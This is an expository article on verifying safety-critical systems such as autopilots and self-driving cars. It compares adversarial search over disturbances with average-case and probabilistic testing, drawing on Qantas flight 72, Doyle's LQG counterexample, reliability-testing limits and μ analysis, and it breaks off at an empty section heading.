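# Worst-case and average-case verification of safety-critical systems by adversarial search over disturbances

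## Disturbances, failures and the three questions a test can ask

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy property. Examples include autopilots, self-driving cars, ship navigation systems and the computers that keep airliners from colliding. Before such a system goes into service, its engineers need to know how it will behave under conditions they do not control, such as gusts, faulty sensors or a driver in the next lane who brakes without warning. They can simulate many ordinary trips and measure how well the system does on average. They can also write a program, called an adversary, that chooses the conditions itself and looks for ones that make the system fail. This is called adversarial search. A system that does well on almost every trip may still fail under one rare combination of events, so the two methods can give opposite impressions of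 it.

Qantas flight 72 met such a combination on 7 October 2008. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to put out false spikes. Among other things, these units measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. To guard against bad readings, the flight control computers compared the three values, and if the first or second strayed far from the others, they used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), found that this algorithm could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers pitched the nose down. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had missed the flaw during development in 1991 and 1992. The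 accident is the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem of validating the safety of systems in which software and physical machinery interact over time. The system under test is the controller or design that engineers are checking, together with the machine it controls. On flight 72, that means the flight computers and the aircraft. The system's environment is the air, road, sea or other traffic around it. A disturbance is any uncertain input that the designer does not control, such as wind, sensor noise, a wrong figure for the vehicle's mass, or another driver's behaviour. Failures usually require a sequence of disturbances. The computers on flight 72 could handle a single spike, but failed when another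 came 1.2 seconds later. The search is hard because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every time step.

A specification is a precise statement of what must never happen or must always hold. For example, Corso and colleagues specify that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A counterexample is a concrete disturbance sequence under which the system violates its specification. Many specifications also yield a robustness score, which measures how far a run stayed from violating the specification and is negative if the run violated it. If two aircraft at the same height come no closer than 700 feet horizontally, the score is 200 because they stayed 200 feet beyond the 500-foot limit. A run with a score of 5 also passes, but an engineer would want to examine it because it came close to a violation.

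Engineers describe disturbances in two ways. A disturbance set contains every disturbance the system has to withstand and is usually defined by bounds, such as a maximum gust speed. A disturbance model is a probability distribution that gives how likely each disturbance is in operation. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, the disturbance is noise added to the position at which a self-driving system perceives the nearest vehicle, and the model gives a probability density to each possible course of that noise over time. There is some dispute over which description is more realistic. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), most work on safe controllers assumes disturbances with known bounds, an assumption that seldom holds in practice and makes the controllers too cautious. If disturbances have no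 bound, there may be no worst one to find, and engineers then have to work with probabilities.

### Average cost, failure probability and worst case

Let w be a whole disturbance sequence, p the disturbance model and W the disturbance set. Let J(w) be a number that is higher when the run produced by w goes worse, such as fuel burned or distance off course. Three measures of the system follow.

Average cost = E[J(w)], the mean cost over sequences drawn from p.

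Failure probability = Pr[the run under w violates the specification], again with w drawn from p.

Worst-case cost = max J(w) over all w in W; the sequence that attains it is the worst case.

The average weights each run by its probability, so a disastrous run with a probability of one in a million adds only a millionth of its cost. The failure probability counts every violation as one and every other run as zero, however close that run came to a violation. The worst case does not depend on how often runs occur, so defining it requires only the disturbance set, not a probability distribution over it.

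A great deal therefore depends on where the designer draws the edge of the set. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) compares two controllers for a simple plant with two uncertain parameters. Controller A kept the plant stable for every combination inside the assumed bounds, while controller B failed on about 0.02% of them, so A is better by the worst-case standard. But in the paper's disturbance model, the real parameters fell outside the bounds about 9% of the time, and A performed badly there. Over all draws, A went unstable 2.3% of the time, 112 times as often as B. The example proves that such reversals can happen and that a guarantee over a set doesn't cover anything outside it. It doesn't show how common the reversals are, because Chen and colleagues chose the numbers to make a point and the plant is very simple.

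### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues sort the tests themselves by the question that each one answers.

Falsification searches for a counterexample, any w for which the run violates the specification. It does not require probabilities, and it suits a design still under development because an engineer can replay the counterexample, see what went wrong and fix the design.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the counterexample with the highest probability under the disturbance model, that is, the w that maximises p(w) among all w that violate the specification. *Adaptive Stress Testing* presents a method for this task and explains why it is useful. In applications such as driving, no design can eliminate failures completely, so showing that one exists tells an engineer little. For example, a car cannot avoid a pedestrian who leaps out from behind a van one metre ahead. An engineer would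 rather know about more likely failures, such as an ordinary lane change that ends in a collision.

Failure probability estimation estimates Pr[violation], which regulators and certifiers need when they decide whether a system is acceptable. This differs from the probability of the most-likely failure. Suppose a system has one counterexample with a probability of one in a million and ten thousand others with a probability of one in a hundred million each. The first is the most-likely failure, but the others together make up about 99% of the failure probability, so repairing only the first would reduce the total only slightly.

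Other industries have adopted the same division into three tasks. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) restates them for ships, with the courses of other vessels as the disturbance and a collision as the failure.

### Testing, proof and what the tester can see

*Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) defines testing as checking the specification on a finite number of chosen inputs, and verification as proving that it holds for every input in a set, which may be infinite. Falsification searches that same set, but only for an input that violates the specification. Verifying a system means showing that no such input exists, so a single counterexample proves that the system fails its specification. A search that finds none does not prove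 that the system meets it, because any finite number of tests leaves almost all of a continuous range of inputs untested. A companion article to the survey from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure one can be of a system's safety after such a search.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the reliability of programs* that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was the multiplication circuit of his university's computer, which multiplied 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications at 2¹⁴ per second would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that anyone who wants certainty has to reason from the mechanism's internal structure.

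White-box methods use a system's equations or code, while black-box methods feed in disturbances and observe the output. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown to outsiders or too complex to reason about. Sitorus and colleagues add the case of a supplier who hides the model to protect trade secrets. Size alone can make a system a black box. Corso and colleagues note that a prover can work through the weights of a small neural network, but generally not those of a network with millions or billions of parameters. White-box proofs cover every case but soon become unmanageable as systems grow. Black-box searches work on any system that a computer can simulate, but a search that finds no fault does not prove that none exists.

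In engineering, "verification" also has a looser meaning and is paired with "validation". NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as showing, by test, inspection or analysis, that a product complies with each of its written requirements. Validation shows that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. NASA's *Product Validation* warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, typically because the requirements left out something the users needed. Adversarial search does not amount to a proof, but it has elements of both verification and validation in this looser sense. Kapinski and colleagues treat it under verification because it checks a formal requirement, while Corso and colleagues prefer to call it validation because it exercises a complete prototype in a simulated operating environment.

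### An example small enough to count

Let x be a vehicle's distance from its intended course, with upwards as the positive direction. At each time step the controller removes a tenth of the deviation and a gust moves the vehicle one unit up or down:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0.

Each w is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. A run lasts 22 steps, and it fails if x reaches 9.

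Upward and downward gusts cancel on average, so the mean of x is zero at every step. The typical size of x at step 22 (the square root of the mean of x²) is about 2.3. The limit of 9 is nearly four times that, so an engineer who looked only at these figures would think the design had a comfortable safety margin.

If every gust pushes upwards, the deviation follows x(t) = 10(1 − 0.9ᵗ), giving 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. It reaches 8.906 after 21 steps and 9.015 after 22, just over the limit of 9, so the run fails. If the robustness score is 9 minus the highest x in the run, this run scores about −0.015. The earliest gust matters least, because the controller has the longest time to correct for it, but reversing even that one lowers the final x by 0.219, to 8.796. So exactly one of the 2²² = 4,194,304 possible sequences is a counterexample, and the failure probability is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. With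 a single counterexample, the worst case and the most likely failure are the same sequence.

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo testing, draws disturbances from a fixed distribution and simulates each one. With a simulation budget (the number of runs a search may use) of ten thousand, it has about a 0.24% chance of hitting the one bad sequence, and if it misses, the engineer sees only successes.

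An adversary that always pushes the state away from zero, starting upwards, does far better. It applies +1 at the start, observes that x is positive, keeps applying +1, and reaches the failure after 22 steps, in its first run. It succeeds because it can observe x and because somebody gave it a rule that happens to suit this system. If it had started downwards, it would have ended at −9.015, which does not count as a failure here, and it would have needed a second run. For an autopilot or a car, nobody knows the right rule beforehand, so the search has to discover it.

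If no gust could exceed 0.9, we could also prove that the system in the example is safe. Whenever x is below 9, the next x is below 0.9 × 9 + 0.9 = 9, so a system that starts below 9 stays safe forever. This is verification in the strict sense, and it is a white-box argument because it uses the equation. The proof fails if a gust of size 1 is possible.

Whether the sequence the adversary found is worth worrying about depends partly on its real probability. The figure of one in four million holds only if gusts are independent, but real wind tends to keep blowing in the same direction. If each gust repeats the direction of the last one nine times out of ten, upward and downward gusts are still equally common overall, but the chance of 22 upward gusts in a row becomes ½ × 0.9²¹, or about 5.5%. About one run in eighteen then fails, although the system, the disturbance set and the counterexample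 are unchanged.

The harm a failure does matters as much as its probability. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, about 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, which causes multiple deaths. If the 22 steps stood for one hour of flight and gusts were independent, the failure in the example would be well within the limit for a major failure. It would be acceptable as a hazardous failure only because the FAA tolerates a factor of three at that level, and it would be some 240 times too frequent for a catastrophic one. The upset on flight 72 counted as hazardous. It occurred once in 28 million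 hours, or roughly 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which was within what the certification rules accepted, but Airbus still redesigned the algorithm.

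## Theory: what averages and random samples reveal about the worst case

For some machines, control engineers can calculate the controller with the best possible average performance. Even that controller may have almost no safety margin, so a tiny error in the designer's model would make the machine unstable. The best-known example comes from linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

### An optimal controller with no margin

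LQG control deals with a machine that obeys linear equations and is subject to random noise:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + process noise

y = Cx + measurement noise

Here x is the machine's state (its position and speed, for example), u is the control input and y is the sensor reading. The noise is Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve. The designer picks weights Q and R, and the method yields the controller that minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises straying from the target and using control effort. The online exposition *no gain margins lqg* (2017) explains that this controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the noisy readings, with a regulator, which multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. The designer can work out each part separately, and the combination is still optimal.

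Engineers already knew that the regulator, when it receives the exact state, keeps the machine stable as long as the actuator has more than half the strength the designer assumed. Nobody had settled whether the full controller, which includes the filter, has any such guarantee until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

Doyle's proof is a machine with two state variables:

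dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The same process noise w, of intensity σ, acts on both variables, and noise v of intensity 1 corrupts the sensor. The running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The factor m is the actuator's true strength, which the designer assumes is 1. Under that assumption, the best regulator sets u to −f times the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The best filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted sensor readings, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

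The machine and the filter together have four variables. They are stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive, and m enters two of the coefficients:

linear coefficient = d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

constant term = 1 + (1 − m)df

The constant term is 1 at m = 1, falls as m rises, and reaches zero at m = 1 + 1/(df), so an actuator that is too strong by a fraction 1/(df) makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 1, that fraction is 5.6%. Since d and f are never below 4, no choice of q and σ raises it above 6.25%, and large values of q and σ make it arbitrarily small. If d and f are both 10,000, an excess of one part in a hundred million is enough to make the system unstable. The linear coefficient limits how weak the actuator can be, and that margin also shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow.

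The filter causes this. With exact measurements of both variables, the same regulator keeps the machine stable for every m above 2/f, and 2/f is at most one half. The filter predicts the machine's motion by assuming that m = 1, so its predictions are wrong when m differs from 1, and the large gains d and f feed the errors back into the machine. A large q penalises deviations heavily, and a large σ assumes strong disturbances. Doyle pointed out the irony that engineers of the time often used such settings to make a design less sensitive.

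The average cost does not reveal the instability, because the disturbance model leaves out errors in m and the designer calculates the cost with m equal to 1 in every run. A million random runs from that model would all remain stable, while a search that could vary m by 7% would find the instability at once. If the model had included even a small probability of an unstable m, the average cost would have been infinite and the designer would have seen the problem. An average can therefore reveal a failure only if its distribution includes the conditions that cause it.

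One counterexample proves that LQG controllers as a class have no guaranteed margin, but it does not show that most of them are fragile. The counterexample is also unusual because the same noise drives both variables. If the noise enters only the second equation, alongside the control input, increasing σ has the opposite effect. With q = 1, the upper limit on m rises from 1.08 at σ = 1 to about 6 at σ = 10⁶. Doyle's practical advice was only that designers have to test the margins of each design.

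Averages can also mislead when the model includes every disturbance. Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, note that minimising expected cost can produce a design that performs poorly under some disturbances and makes up for it by performing very well under others. They added a variance penalty to discourage this. In a robot navigation problem the penalty lowered the average cost as well, but in a problem where two robots push a box it made no clear difference.

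### What clean runs establish

Suppose that an engineer draws disturbances at random, simulates n runs and sees no failure. If the failure probability is P and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − P)ⁿ. The engineer can rule out any P that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The boundary lies where

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small P, ln(1 − P) ≈ −P, so after n runs without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

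The 95% confidence means that if the failure probability P were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty series of n runs would finish without a failure. Estimating how likely this particular system is to meet the limit also requires a judgement, made before the test, about how reliable it is. The rule also assumes that the runs follow the same disturbance model as real operation, that nobody changes the system during the series, and that the tester recognises every failure.

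The small vehicle described earlier fails only when 22 gusts in a row push it upwards. After ten thousand runs without a failure, an engineer can conclude that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the gusts are independent, the true probability is about 1,250 times smaller, so the bound is correct but a poor estimate of the actual risk. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the engineer needs about 12.6 million random runs. That is three times the number of possible sequences, because random sampling repeats some sequences before it reaches others. If the gusts are persistent and the failure probability is 5.5%, 54 runs are enough. Random sampling works well for frequent failures, but the number of runs it needs grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability.

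To support a claim that an airliner has less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, an engineer needs three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Even if the Airbus A330 and A340 fleet had flown its 28 million hours without the upset on flight 72, the record would have supported only an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per ten million hours. Similar arithmetic applies to road mileage for self-driving cars.

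### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 examined whether better use of test results could avoid these numbers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) started from a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Software does not wear out, but its inputs arrive at random, so it fails at random times. A system that only just met the requirement would fail once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with ten thousand copies.

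Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers have already found and repaired. In one experiment, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are generous because they assume that the trend continues that far, which nothing guarantees.

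Slow systems that run quickly on a test bench are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control computer receives about ten inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down for the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which the tester starts with a degree of belief and updates it. Assume a constant failure rate and a tester with no earlier opinion about it. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

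t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure thus has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further million is only about one in a thousand. A tester who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion, unless other evidence already supports a strong belief in the system.

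Littlewood and Strigini looked for such evidence. A development method's good record adds only a little confidence. If all n previous products succeeded, and the tester had no earlier opinion, the expected chance that the next succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. Repairs bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Formal proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the product and its surroundings that may be inaccurate. Combining all this evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to show that a system meets such requirements.

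Faster computers have changed part of this argument. Ten thousand processors, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, could get through three billion hours in under two weeks. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. The doubt then concerns the test equipment and the program that judges whether each output is correct. If the wind model is faulty, for example, three billion simulated hours measure the failure rate under the wrong wind conditions. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to their earlier paper, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. How much a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

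Littlewood and Strigini describe how the civil aviation software standard prescribed good development practice instead of setting a numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Such practice may well produce safe software, but following it does not establish a failure rate.

### Bounding the worst case from samples

A pass or fail result discards much of what a simulation produces. If the engineer also records the cost of each run, random samples can support a statement about the worst cases. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived the number of samples needed, and Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the theorem. Draw N independent disturbances and note the largest cost. If

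N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance has a probability of at most ε of producing a higher cost.

The proof resembles the one for clean runs. The largest sampled cost falls below the costs in the worst fraction ε of cases only if all N draws miss that fraction, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring this probability to be at most δ gives the formula. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, N is 299.

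The required number of samples stays at 299 whether the system has two uncertain parameters or two thousand. This makes the method attractive when the exact worst case is too hard to compute, as it often is. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, proved that the guarantee holds even if the cost does not have a continuous distribution, so engineers can apply it to any quantity they can measure. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (2023) applies it to the time that a controller needs to compute its next command. The longest time recorded in N random situations exceeds the time needed in all but a small fraction of cases.

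The guarantee applies to a design the engineer chose before drawing the samples. Someone who tests a hundred controllers on the same samples and keeps the best may have picked a lucky one. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this and raises N from 299 to only 757. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to choose among controllers, and allows the limit to be the r-th worst result instead of the worst. Its guarantee covers each performance measure separately, so a new run may still do worse than expected on one of them.

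The bound does not limit how bad the remaining cases can be. If the cost function is 1 for 99.99% of runs and a million for the rest, 299 samples will probably all give 1, and it will be true that at most 1% of cases are worse than the worst sample. For the small vehicle, the failing sequence is only about 1/42,000 of that 1%. An engineer who wants to leave out no more than a billionth of cases again needs three billion samples.

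Extreme-value theory tries to go further, by extrapolating from the largest costs in the sample to costs that no run has reached. Dawson and Fan divide their simulations into M blocks of N runs and keep only the largest cost in each block. According to the theorem they use, if these maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a fixed shape as N grows, that shape has to be a generalised extreme value distribution:

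G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ is the location, s the scale and ξ the shape of the distribution. The sign of ξ matters most. If ξ is negative, the costs have a finite ceiling at μ − s/ξ, which the engineer can estimate. If ξ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling, and the engineer can only give a level that the maxima seldom exceed.

Dawson and Fan tried this on a small ground robot that finds its position from two radio beacons and drives through a narrow gap. They simulated 1,000 blocks of 1,000 runs and fitted the distribution to the largest error in the robot's position estimate in each block. The upper estimate of ξ, at the 97% level, was 0.059, so they could not conclude that the error has a ceiling. They gave a high-confidence bound of 0.21 metres. The fitted distribution describes the largest error in 1,000 runs, so a block of that size should rarely exceed the bound,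 but a longer series may well exceed it. The fit agreed with simulated maxima, but this comparison tests it only over the range of errors that simulation can reach.

The method assumes independent draws from the true disturbance model, blocks large enough for the theorem to be a good approximation, and a tail that continues in the same way beyond the data. The last assumption is doubtful for software because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a specific combination of events can make a program fail without any gradual build-up of stress. The upset on flight 72 was of this kind, so it might never have been predictable from a series of milder upsets. The small vehicle violates the theorem's conditions. Its highest possible deviation has a positive probability, so as blocks grow, their maxima all end up at that value instead of settling into a curve. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that sampling alone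 needs very many runs to capture rare events. They suggest adding adversarial testing or importance sampling, which draws dangerous disturbances more often and then corrects for it.

### The case for probability

Even so, the worst case is not a better basis for decisions than the average. Suppose that an airline can afford to repair only one of two faults. Fault A causes a crash that kills 200 people once in 10¹² flight hours, and fault B kills two people once in 10⁷ hours. Over 100 million hours of fleet operation, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 from A and 20 from B. An airline that ranked the faults by their worst cases would repair A and leave the far deadlier fault in place. B is still a hundred times worse if the airline counts each death from A ten times, on the reasonable view that 200 deaths in one accident are worse than 200 separate deaths.

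Knowing the worst case but not its probability is often not enough to rank designs either. No car can avoid every pedestrian, so all cars share the same worst outcome, and buyers and regulators need to know how often it happens. The probability is also needed to decide whether a new machine should replace an old practice. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes quite often, so a moderately reliable robot could reduce the total harm even though its worst failure is fatal.

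Crespo, Kenny and Giesy observe in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification* that methods built around the worst case tend to produce complicated controllers, and they list accepting a small probability of violation among the alternatives. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) starts from the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, and argues that an engineer who cannot quantify software failures may miss worthwhile reductions in risk. Ashmore shows that they can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that this is practical in every case.

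If the disturbance model is trustworthy, a decision should weigh expected harm, which is an average of the harm from each outcome, weighted by probability. The problem with Doyle's controller is not an objection to this kind of average, provided that the model includes the errors that matter and gives them roughly the right probabilities.

### Errors in the tails and failures that share a cause

Small mistakes about rare disturbances can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. Suppose gusts follow a bell curve and a system fails when one exceeds six standard deviations. The probability of failure is about one in a billion per gust. If one gust in ten thousand instead comes from a storm in which the spread is five times as large, the probability rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, some 12,000 times higher. Yet a record of 1,000 gusts has a 90% chance of containing no storm gusts, in which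 case an engineer who fitted a bell curve to it would have no reason to suspect the error.

Assuming independence where there is none has a similar effect. Engineers often protect a system by running three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the vote fails about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, the probability of failure is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

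The evidence suggests that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but their failures coincided far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons: separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. To illustrate the second reason, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a random 7% of those, and that none fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. Two given versions fail together on 0.0049% of inputs, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

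Testing may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of several hundred.

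These errors weaken the case for relying on a single probability, but they affect the worst-case approach too, because its disturbance set is also a model of the world. Crespo and colleagues remark that a guarantee is only as trustworthy as the uncertainty model behind it, whether that model is a set or a distribution.

An engineer who doubts the disturbance model can calculate expected harm under several plausible models and see whether the decision changes. Littlewood and Strigini recommend doing at least this for the reliability figures used in a risk analysis. They also cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which no analysis may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need more safety than that have to add separate protection, because nobody can demonstrate that the software alone provides it.

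Sometimes a design change makes the disputed probability irrelevant. The small vehicle's probability of reaching its limit of 9 depends on whether gusts are independent or persistent, which an engineer with no wind records cannot tell. But if the controller removes 12% of the deviation at each step instead of 10%, gusts of size 1 can never push the vehicle beyond 1/0.12, or about 8.3, so it stays below the limit in both kinds of wind.

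## Theory: proving a bound on the worst case

The argument that proved the small vehicle safe when no gust exceeds 0.9 also gives a bound on the worst case for stronger gusts. Take the original controller, x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), and let each gust w have any value from −1 to +1. If the deviation is at most 10 in either direction at one step, then at the next step

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

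A vehicle that starts on course therefore never strays more than 10 units off course. The proof covers all gust sequences of any length, which no search can do.

No bound below 10 holds for all time, since a steady gust of +1 brings the deviation arbitrarily close to 10. Over 22 steps, though, the deviation cannot exceed 9.015. If the limit were 9.5, every 22-step run would be safe, but the bound of 10 would not prove it. Engineers call a bound conservative when it lies above the true worst case. Because a bound may be conservative, one that exceeds the limit is not evidence that the system can fail. The worst-case cost is at least as high as the cost of any simulated run and no higher than any proven bound.

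### Energy gain

For larger systems, engineers need bounds that a computer can calculate. One of the most common is the H-infinity norm, the largest energy gain from disturbance to error. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time, and the norm compares the square roots of two energies:

H-infinity norm = max √(Σ e(t)²) / √(Σ w(t)²).

Here e is the error, w is the disturbance, and the maximum runs over all disturbances of finite energy, with the system starting at rest. For a linear system with constant coefficients, the norm equals the highest peak of the frequency response, which is the factor by which the system amplifies a sine wave at each frequency. The small vehicle's norm is 10, its amplification factor for a steady wind. For gusts that reverse at every step, the factor is only 0.53.

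The H-infinity norm does not require probabilities for the disturbances. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) contrasts the Kalman filter of LQG control, which minimises the expected error under assumed noise statistics, with an H-infinity filter, which minimises the worst error that unknown disturbances can cause.

An energy bound only weakly limits any single peak. Ho (2026) points out in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* that one large excursion can be offset by many small ones. Twenty-two gusts of size 1 have an energy of 22, so the small vehicle's deviations can have an energy of at most 10² × 22 = 2,200. That would allow a single deviation of 47, five times what the vehicle can actually reach. Engineers who care about peaks can instead calculate the gain from disturbance energy to peak error. For the small vehicle over 22 steps, this gain is 2.28, which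 limits the deviation to 10.7.

### Uncertain parameters

The structured singular value, written μ, measures how large errors in the model, such as a wrong mass or actuator strength, can become before they make a system unstable. Engineers scale each uncertain parameter so that 0 is its expected value and ±1 are the ends of its assumed range. They look for the largest k for which the system is stable under every combination of parameters between −k and k. If this k is above 1, the system is stable over the whole assumed range. At a given frequency, μ is 1 divided by the smallest k at which some combination sustains an oscillation at that frequency. The highest μ over all frequencies gives the margin. For Doyle's LQG example with q = σ = 1, where only the actuator strength is uncertain, this kind of analysis would find the 5.6% margin directly.

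"Structured" means that the analysis tracks where each error enters. Suppose a feedback loop contains two uncertain factors, δ₁ and δ₂, and the rest of the loop multiplies a signal by 10 on the way from one to the other and by 0.1 on the way back. A full trip round the loop multiplies the signal by 10 × 0.1 × δ₁δ₂ = δ₁δ₂, so the loop is stable as long as both factors are smaller than 1. An analysis that ignored the structure would also allow for errors that feed the amplified signal straight back to where it came from. It could guarantee stability only for factors smaller than 0.1, which is conservative by a factor of ten.

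Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so every known method can take impractically long when there are many parameters. Roos, Biannic and Evain, in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ-analysis*, describe how engineers instead compute two bounds on μ, one from a guarantee and the other from a concrete bad combination of parameters. After decades of work on closing the gap, the two bounds nearly coincide in most cases, with reasonable computing time. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and an engineer can see from the gap whether a particular system is one of them.

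Roos and colleagues tested their tools on a model of a satellite with flexible solar panels and sloshing fuel. It had 21 state variables and 17 uncertain parameters, each of which could vary by 11%. They used the H-infinity norm to measure how strongly a disturbing torque could affect the satellite's pointing. With every parameter at its expected value, the norm was 0.0101. In 100,000 random samples, which took 1,300 seconds, the highest value was 0.0111, so the uncertainties seemed to have little effect. A μ-based search took nine seconds and found a combination of parameters with a norm of 0.0289. Its peak lay at a frequency well away from those of the panels and the fuel, where engineers would have had little reason to look. With that combination, a torque oscillating at the peak frequency produced a pointing error about 15 times as large as in the worst random sample.

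Whether this matters depends on how likely the combination is, and ordinary μ analysis gives no answer. Probabilistic μ analysis does. A computer divides the range of the parameters into boxes, and tries to prove for each box that all of it is acceptable or that all of it is unacceptable. It splits the undecided boxes and tries again. If p(bad) is the probability of the boxes that it has proved unacceptable, then

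p(bad) ≤ failure probability ≤ p(bad) + p(undecided).

For the satellite, Roos and colleagues counted any norm above 0.0101 in the band around the newly found peak as a failure. If every value in the 11% range is equally likely, the probability of failure is at most one in 100,000. If the parameters follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.2 on the scaled range, the probability is below two in 100 million. Roos and colleagues conclude that engineers who know the parameters this well have no reason to reject the design.

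That seems right, but the calculation treats the parameters as independent. It also gives a probability per satellite, not per hour, because a satellite built with the bad combination may keep it for its whole life.

The method's computation time depends less on the number of parameters than on how many of them matter. Earlier tools could handle four or five parameters. The new one took between 2 and 19 seconds on eight test systems with up to 23 uncertain parameters, and in seven of them it left at most 1% of the range undecided. In the eighth, a missile with only four parameters, 8% remained undecided after seven seconds and 2% after nearly two minutes. Roos and colleagues expect that there will always be unfavourable cases.

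### Systems that change during the run

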